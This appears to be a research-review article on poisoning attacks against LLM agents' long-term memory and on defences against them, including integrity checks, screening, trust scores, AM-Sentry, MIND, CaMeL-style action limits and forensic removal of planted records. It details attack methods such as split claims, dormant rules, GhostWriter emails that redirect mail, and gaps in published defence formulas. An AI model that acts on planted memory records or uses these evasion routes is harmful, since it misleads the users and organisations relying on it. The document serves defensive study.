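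Much of the coverage theorem follows from its definitions. A storage attack must change the saved history, and a hash check flags any such change. The researchers acknowledge that their classification covers every single-change attack "by construction". The proof for the content layer is narrower than the theorem, because it covers only the forgeries that the check can detect, which are those visible in the provenance record. A false document from an approved source would pass.

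The claim about instruction filters is more substantial, but the argument for it has a gap. The argument is that a filter can't distinguish two differently worded prompts that affect the model in the same way unless it runs the model. But a filter could distinguish them by their wording. The conclusion is still plausible, because a colleague's legitimate instruction can look just like an attacker's, as in the shared threads described earlier.

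### What the experiments found

The experiments comprised 3,249 sessions. The hash check detected all 126 storage changes on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and all 126 on GPT-5.4 Mini, with no false alarms in 600 clean sessions. These results are mathematically expected, so they mainly confirm that the software works. Testing the second model adds little evidence because the check does not use the model's output.

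The results are weaker evidence of how much harm the check prevents. Without any defence, the storage changes led Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GLM-4.5-Air to accept the false claim in only 0.1% to 5.6% of turns. The claims included "1 + 1 = 1", which a model can recognise as false. A model has no such basis for judging whether Calder passed a review, so a forged answer about that might succeed far more often.

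Giovanny and colleagues also compared integrity checks with four older defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | Storage changes detected | Instruction overrides detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes, signatures or a trusted ledger | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Four pattern-based defences | 10% | 100% | 35–50% |

The pattern-based defences reacted to phrases such as "peer-reviewed", which also occur in ordinary conversation. A false alarm in every second or third session would make these defences unusable for most companies. But each false-alarm rate comes from only 20 sessions, so the true rates could be much higher or lower. Three of the four defences were also originally designed to restructure prompts, not to detect attacks, so the rates probably depend on how the researchers adapted those defences.

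To test combined attacks, the researchers split a false claim into pieces that looked harmless separately. None of the three defences flagged anything in 120 sessions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite accepted the claim in 19.5% of turns with three pieces, 30.0% with six and 34.1% with ten. Another combined attack, using forged reasoning, also went undetected but never changed either model's answer.

The defences increased the median time per turn by 11.6% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 13.8% (3.3 seconds) on GLM-4.5-Air, missing the researchers' target of less than 5%. Hashing takes microseconds, so most of the increase probably came from variation in the hosted models' response times.

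The researchers tested their system mostly against attacks they had designed themselves, but they set their main targets in advance and released the code, which makes the results easier to check. They also tried ten scenarios from PoisonedRAG, an existing attack that plants false passages in a document collection. The full set of defences cut the attack's success rate from 70% to zero because the planted passages had no provenance records. A passage planted in an approved source would have had a record, so it would not have been blocked for that reason.

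### Authentic records can be false

An integrity check can show that a record is exactly the text the system saved, but not that the text is true. The contractor did send the false claim that the team had chosen Calder, and the software stored it unaltered, so the hash matches, the signature is valid and the chain is unbroken. If the assistant labels the note as verified, the finance director may trust it more.

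The check is still useful if the signed record includes its author. The contractor then can't edit the database to make the note appear to come from the project manager, so controls that depend on authorship can rely on the recorded name. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) treats authority laundering, described earlier, as the central problem. A valid signature doesn't prevent it, because the assistant could drop the contractor's name from a summary and sign the result.

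For some claims, the software can compare memory with a separate record of what happened. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) addresses attacks in which a false memory persuades an agent that it has already completed a safety step. Trusted code logs each safety-critical action when it runs, in a keyed chain that the attacker can't alter. If the agent proposes to skip a step, the software first looks for that action in the log:

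$$\exists\, e \in \text{log}: \quad \text{action}(e) = S \ \text{ and } \ \text{subject}(e) = x$$

Here $S$ is the required step and $x$ is the person or thing it concerns. A payment assistant could use this to confirm that it had checked a supplier's bank details, but not that a team had chosen Calder in a meeting, because no trusted code recorded that decision.

### Which attack routes verification stops

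Verification works best against attackers who tamper with the stored history or the text retrieved from it. It does little against attackers who simply use the system or write documents, and who need much less access.

| Attack route | Does verification stop it? |
|---|---|
| Planting a rule in a shared thread or a record in a memory bank | No, because the system saved the attacker's input normally |
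| Hiding instructions in a document, or in a link that fills in a prompt | No, although a provenance record may identify the source |
| Typing a fake history into a single message | No, because the message itself is genuine |
| Editing the database | Yes, if the attacker can't use the key, but standing instructions need their own signatures |
| Changing text between the database and the model | Yes, if the check runs after the point where the attacker makes the change |
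| Sending a forged history from a browser | Yes, if the server signs the history and checks it on return, though a visitor could resubmit an older signed copy |
| Editing a saved session file | Yes, if the key is not on the same computer |
| Restoring an old copy | Only if the software has recorded the latest state elsewhere |
| Using a stolen login token | Usually not, because the server treats the attacker as the user |
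| Changing the ranking or search filters | No, because every record that the software returns is genuine |

Verifiable Conversation Transcript could stop some attacks that use stolen tokens, because the user's device must sign each change to the account. An attacker with only a token could not create that signature. Malware on the device might still be able to sign changes, since the device holds the material from which it derives the signing key.

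## Screening recalled content, restricting actions and removing planted records

The contractor's note about Calder passes an integrity check because the system saved it. To stop the note, a company has to screen its content, limit the actions it can trigger, or remove it afterwards.

### Screening at saving and at recall

Software can screen a record before saving it or each time it recalls it. Before saving, the text's source is usually still available, and rejecting a record keeps it out of later summaries. But the screen can't account for what a later user will ask or which other records will be recalled alongside this one. Screening at recall can consider both, and it can catch records saved before the screen was installed. By then, however, a summary may have dropped the source, and the check delays every request. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes an open-source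 tool, from the security organisation OWASP, that applies detectors and a written policy at both points.

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of screening in a benchmark paper also called *MemPoison*, which is separate from the attack described earlier. They used 1,227 cases, ten models and three memory designs. In some cases, the attacker plants one openly harmful record. In others, the attacker splits a false claim across several harmless-looking records, or plants a rule that takes effect only in one situation, such as an instruction to copy an outsider on the month-end report. The table shows how often the later response matched the attacker's aim, averaged across models.

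| Defence | Applied at | All cases | Single record | Split claim | Dormant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Ranking by source reliability | Recall | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Consistency check | Saving | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language-model judge | Saving | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Combination | Both | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

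The consistency check stopped most single records but missed more of the split claims and dormant rules, which look harmless when the system saves them. Of the separate defences, ranking by source worked best against split claims, probably because that attack fails if one fragment is missing. Ranking by source is only one simple way to screen records at recall, so its weak overall result doesn't show that screening at recall is generally worse. The combination worked best overall and lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks only from 94.4% to 93.8%.

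A-MemGuard, an earlier defence applied when records are recalled, compares the reasoning that different records lead to and drops the outliers. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), this works when an attacker plants few records but fails when they plant many that agree, because the planted records then form the consensus.

### Trust scores

In their January 2026 paper, Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues proposed giving every candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1. A guard model first assesses the assistant's code and answer. The software then looks for dangerous code and known poisoning phrases, compares the answer with the correct one, and lowers the score if it finds a problem. Only records with high scores enter the memory bank. At recall, the software reduces each score according to the record's age, drops records below a threshold, and ranks the rest by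 trust and similarity to the request.

The researchers tested this with 101 attack queries on each of two models, with each model also serving as its own guard. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate records reached the scoring step and the system rejected all of them, including harmless ones, so the memory bank had no malicious records only because it was empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system saved 82 of 151 candidates, every one with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of the 82 were malicious. A recall threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of the malicious records, and no other threshold would have separated them from the 28 harmless ones, since all had the same initial score.

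Reducing scores as records age, like AIM's preference for new records, may help an attacker who writes late. The test also favoured the defence by supplying the correct answers, which a hospital using such an assistant wouldn't have.

When Gao and colleagues retested the scoring defence on their own cases, it cut the attack's success rate from 62.6% to 27.3%. However, dormant rules still worked 37% of the time.

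### AM-Sentry and the GhostWriter attack

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) studied assistants that monitor a user's inbox and calendar. Their attack, GhostWriter, arrives in an email or invitation, so the victim doesn't have to open a document or ask for a summary. In one example, the email gives a false new address for a colleague, and the assistant later sends mail meant for that colleague to the attacker.

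The researchers ran 16 scenarios on five memory systems and four models, including GPT-5.4-mini. The systems saved the planted text about 98% of the time, and the attack took effect in about 60% of cases. They measured this second rate after retrieval, so it isn't an end-to-end rate.

Their defence, AM-Sentry, combines a policy for saving records with an optional screen at recall. The policy has three levels of strictness:

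- The loosest asks a language model whether the record is likely to be useful.
- The middle level has the model score the record's origin, trustworthiness, type and usefulness, and applies a formula.
- The strictest uses a seven-point checklist. It rejects any record that the model considers too likely to cause harm, and a second model then looks for signs that the text manipulated the first.

The recall screen drops records that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. It also drops instructions unless they come from a trusted source.

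Torres and colleagues report that AM-Sentry dramatically reduces GhostWriter's success while preserving the assistant's usefulness. But the middle policy's formula has a weakness. It saves a record only if

$$0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 \quad \text{and} \quad t(1-o) < 0.6$$

where $u$ is usefulness, $r$ is trustworthiness, $t$ is the type and $o$ is the origin. Instructions score 1.0 for type, workflows 0.7, contact details 0.1 and facts 0. Origin scores 1.0 for the user, 0.8 for internal email, 0.5 for a client and 0.2 for an untrusted sender. The table applies the second condition to some possible records. These are calculations from the published scores, not experimental results.

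| Record | $t$ | $o$ | $t(1-o)$ | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction from an untrusted sender | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | No |
| Instruction from a client | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Workflow from an untrusted sender | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Yes |
| New address from an untrusted sender | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | Yes |
| False fact from an untrusted sender | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | Yes |

A statement classed as a fact always passes this condition, whoever made it. The first condition may not block it either. If the model rates a colleague's new address as essential ($u = 1$) but untrustworthy ($r = 0$), the total is 0.6 and the policy saves it. The contractor's note about Calder would pass easily because it would be rated as a useful fact from someone inside the project.

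The strictest policy could reject the false address because its checklist includes whether a record could change the assistant's behaviour. But a genuine change of address would have the same effect, so how often the policy rejects genuine updates depends on how well the model distinguishes them from false ones.

### MIND

Asking a language model to check every recalled record is slow. *MIND* (Liu, He and colleagues, July 2026) replaces the language-model judge with a small trained filter that looks for signs that a record is diverting the assistant from the user's original request.

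For each recalled record, the filter takes two internal states of a language model, one after the original request and one after the record. An encoder compresses this pair, $X$, into a shorter representation, $Z$. Training aims to minimise

$$I(Z;X) - \alpha I(Z;Y)$$

Here $Y$ is whether the record is harmless, $I$ measures how much information two quantities share, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The first term removes repetitive detail, and the second keeps whatever helps identify planted records. The software passes a record to the assistant only if its representation $z$ falls on the safe side of every one of $K$ learned boundaries:

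$$z^\top w_k < t_k \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K$$

The researchers trained the filter on AgentPoison attacks and tested it on four models. On a set of reasoning questions with triggers not used in training, the filter cut the attack's success rate at the retrieval stage from 46.7% to 19.6%. On multiple-choice questions attacked with MINJA, it cut the injection rate from 49.7% to 4.3%.

The end-to-end results are less impressive. Averaged over the four models, MIND cut the attack's overall success rate on the reasoning questions from 56% to 31%, but three of the competing defences cut it to about 32%. One of them simply filters out text to which a language model assigns a low probability. MIND's main advantage over A-MemGuard, another of the three, is speed. Each reasoning task took about 23 seconds with MIND, the same as with no defence, and 78 seconds with A-MemGuard. MIND's overhead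 is more noticeable on short tasks, where GPT-4o-mini took 9.3 seconds per multiple-choice question with it and 5.3 without.

Companies that use a closed model can't read its internal states, so Liu and colleagues ran a small open model alongside it and used that model's states instead. The main experiments used existing attacks, none of which tried to evade the filter. The approach might also miss the note about Calder. The director asks which supplier to use and the note answers that question, so the note may not pull the assistant away from the request.

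### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops known attacks may fail once attackers learn how it works. *Hidden in Memory* tested this by rerunning its search for effective attack wording with access to the defended prompt format. It compared several ways of telling a model not to save memories from outside documents.

Adding a few rules to the system prompt barely helped GPT-5.4, which still saved 96.8% of the false memories about conversational behaviour. Two other defences did much better. One automatically refined the rules against evasive attacks. The other combined simple rules with spotlighting, which puts markers around outside text and reminds the model not to save anything from it. The table shows the share of false memories saved when the model managed its own memory.

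| Model | No defence | Refined rules: original attack | Refined rules: adapted attack | Rules and markers: original attack | Rules and markers: adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
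| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |

The refined rules appeared to stop the original attack almost completely on every model, but the adapted attack succeeded ten times as often on Kimi K2.6. (For DeepSeek, the paper's text gives 21.8% instead of 25.2%.) Rules and markers stayed effective on Kimi but worked poorly on DeepSeek from the start, so a company would have to test these defenses on its own model.

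The adapted wording was sometimes less effective than the original, for example on DeepSeek with rules and markers. The search didn't always find the best attack, so a determined attacker could do better than these figures.

The refined rules did not stop models from saving memories when users directly asked them to. By design, strict spotlighting prevents the assistant from learning useful facts from a document unless the user repeats them.

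The researchers also tried detecting attacks before the assistant read the document. Classifiers that examine a model's internal activity separated poisoned documents from clean ones well, scoring above 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this score measures how well a detector ranks documents, not how many harmless ones it would flag in a store where attacks are rare.

### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

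Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 100,000 saved records, of which 10 are planted. Its detector catches 95% of planted records and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 planted records | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 99,990 genuine records | About 1,000 | About 98,990 |

The detector finds 9 or 10 planted records but also raises about 1,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is

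$$\frac{9.5}{9.5 + 999.9} \approx 0.9\%$$

A reviewer who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 34 hours to check them all. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine record in 10,000.

Published detectors are less accurate than the example assumes. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on memory poisoning. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.7% of attacks and flagged 1.0% of harmless text. At those rates, the company above would get about 7 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. PIGuard flagged only 0.33% of harmless text but caught just 38.3% of attacks. PromptArmor caught 84% of attacks that contained obvious signs such as commands, but 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work.

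Adding a second detector and acting only when both flag a record could greatly reduce false alarms. If their mistakes were unrelated, two detectors with the illustrative rates would still catch about 9 planted records and raise only 10 false alarms. Real detectors tend to flag the same genuine records, though, so the improvement would be smaller.

The same false-alarm rate has a different effect at recall. If an assistant handles 2,000 requests a day and retrieves five records for each, a 1% rate would withhold about 100 genuine records a day. Nobody has to review them, but some answers would lack information, perhaps including the site engineer's accurate report about Calder's late deliveries.

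### Limiting what recalled text can trigger

Since no detector catches everything, a company also needs controls that still work after planted text reaches the model. The simplest control is to label each recalled record with its author and source, so that the note about Calder appears as the contractor's claim.

Labels take up room in the context, and the software must record the source when it saves content and preserve it through every summary. The model may also ignore the labels. In the email, Slack and web tests by Dash and colleagues, the malicious text came in a labelled block with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. Across their whole benchmark, the agents still saved 34% of the planted instructions in OpenClaw and 67% in Hermes.

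A stricter control prevents recalled text from choosing which tools the assistant uses or what it does with them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such system, called CaMeL. One model turns the user's request into a short program without reading any untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads that text and extracts values such as dates or addresses. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each action against a policy before carrying it out.

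If the director asked such an assistant to pay Calder, a planted record could not add an extra payment or an email to the plan. It might still supply a false account number, but the software would have a record that the number came from a contractor's note. The company could set a policy of accepting account numbers only from its supplier register.

To protect against planted history, the software would have to keep recalled records away from the planning model. The assistant could then no longer use what it remembers about someone's working habits to decide which steps to take. Tasks that depend on instructions in a document, such as carrying out the requests in an email, are also awkward because the assistant makes its plan before reading the document. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies.

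The third control is to ask the later user to confirm consequential actions. For the Calder payment, the request should show that the account number came from a note saved during the contractor's conversation. "Pay Calder £40,000?" alone is little help to a director who already believes the false note. Ordinary software should produce this message from its own records, because a model influenced by the planted text might describe the source misleadingly.

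Confirming actions takes time, and people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. A company can limit the number of requests by asking only when an action is hard to reverse and depends on recalled text. But the assistant still can't complete tasks that need confirmation while the user is away.

None of these controls corrects a slanted summary. If the assistant leaves out the late deliveries, there is no tool call to block and no action to confirm. Labels show only the sources of claims in the summary, so they don't reveal the omission.

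### Finding and removing a planted record

Suppose the project manager learns that the team never chose Calder. The company then has to find the false note and everything that came from it. The table shows an invented log for this case, listing the records that entered each session's context and the records saved from that session.

| Session | User | Records in context | Records saved |
|---|---|---|---|
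| 1 | Contractor | None | A: the team chose Calder |
| 2 | Project assistant | A, and the schedule | B: summary of supplier decisions |
| 3 | Site engineer | The schedule | C: delivery dates |
| 4 | Finance director | B | D: the director prefers Calder |

The first step is to find the planted record. An investigator can start from the bad recommendation in session 4, see that it used record B, and trace B back through session 2 to record A. The software should then stop retrieving A immediately so that A doesn't spread during the rest of the investigation.

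The next step is to list every session that received A, which in this case is only session 2. A company that stopped there would miss the director, whose assistant read the false claim in a summary.

The investigator therefore has to trace the records derived from A. Let $D_0$ contain only the planted record, and let $\text{in}(s)$ and $\text{out}(s)$ be the records that session $s$ received and saved. Each round of tracing adds the output of every session that received a suspect record:

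$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, r : r \in \text{out}(s) \text{ for some session } s \text{ with } \text{in}(s) \cap D_i \neq \varnothing \,\}$$

The search ends when a round adds nothing. Here it finds B, then D, and leaves out C. It also adds session 4 to the list of affected sessions. The log must also include background jobs that merge or shorten memories, since they can create new copies when no user is present.

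This method identifies only suspected copies, because a session may have received the false note and saved something unrelated. The investigator can check a suspected copy with a comparison run that leaves it out, like the one Yang and colleagues recommend. In tests by Gao and colleagues, removing the planted material restored a clean answer in 95.7% of initially corrupted cases with a single record, 92.2% with a dormant rule, and 88.9% with a split claim, for which they had to remove the designated fragments together. They already knew which records to remove, and their software had logged what it retrieved for each request.

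A retrieval log is necessary because an investigator can't reliably reconstruct past retrievals. The store changes as the assistant saves and merges records, so searching it today with last month's request may return different results. The log must also identify the version of each record, since a later edit could remove the false claim. If the company keeps old versions, the log doesn't need to duplicate the text. The log needs its own access limits because it reveals who asked about what, and because an attacker who can alter it can hide the damage.

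Deleting the contractor's conversation would not remove records A, B or D if the system stores them separately. Dash and colleagues show how easily text can outlast its source. When an attacker repeated a claim in the material an agent read, the claim stayed in the condensed version and entered long-term memory in 45% of tests on OpenClaw and 85% on Hermes.

Once the investigator has traced the suspect records, the software should quarantine them by keeping them as evidence but never retrieving them. Deleting them immediately could destroy information needed to continue the trace.

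To restore a clean state, the company could return the whole store to a backup from before session 1, but it would lose genuine work such as record C. It could instead rebuild each affected summary from its genuine sources and check the result. Reusable procedures may need more work, because some agents revise a procedure each time they use it, and later steps can depend on a planted step. The company also needs to restart open sessions, because correcting the store doesn't change what they have already received. Hermes, for example, copies its memory into the context when a session begins.

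Finally, the company has to tell the people who relied on the results. The log shows that the director's session received the false claim and the site engineer's didn't. The director needs to know which statement was false and which answers used it. Cleaning the store doesn't undo decisions based on those answers, such as a signed contract, so the director may have to reopen the choice of supplier or stop a payment.
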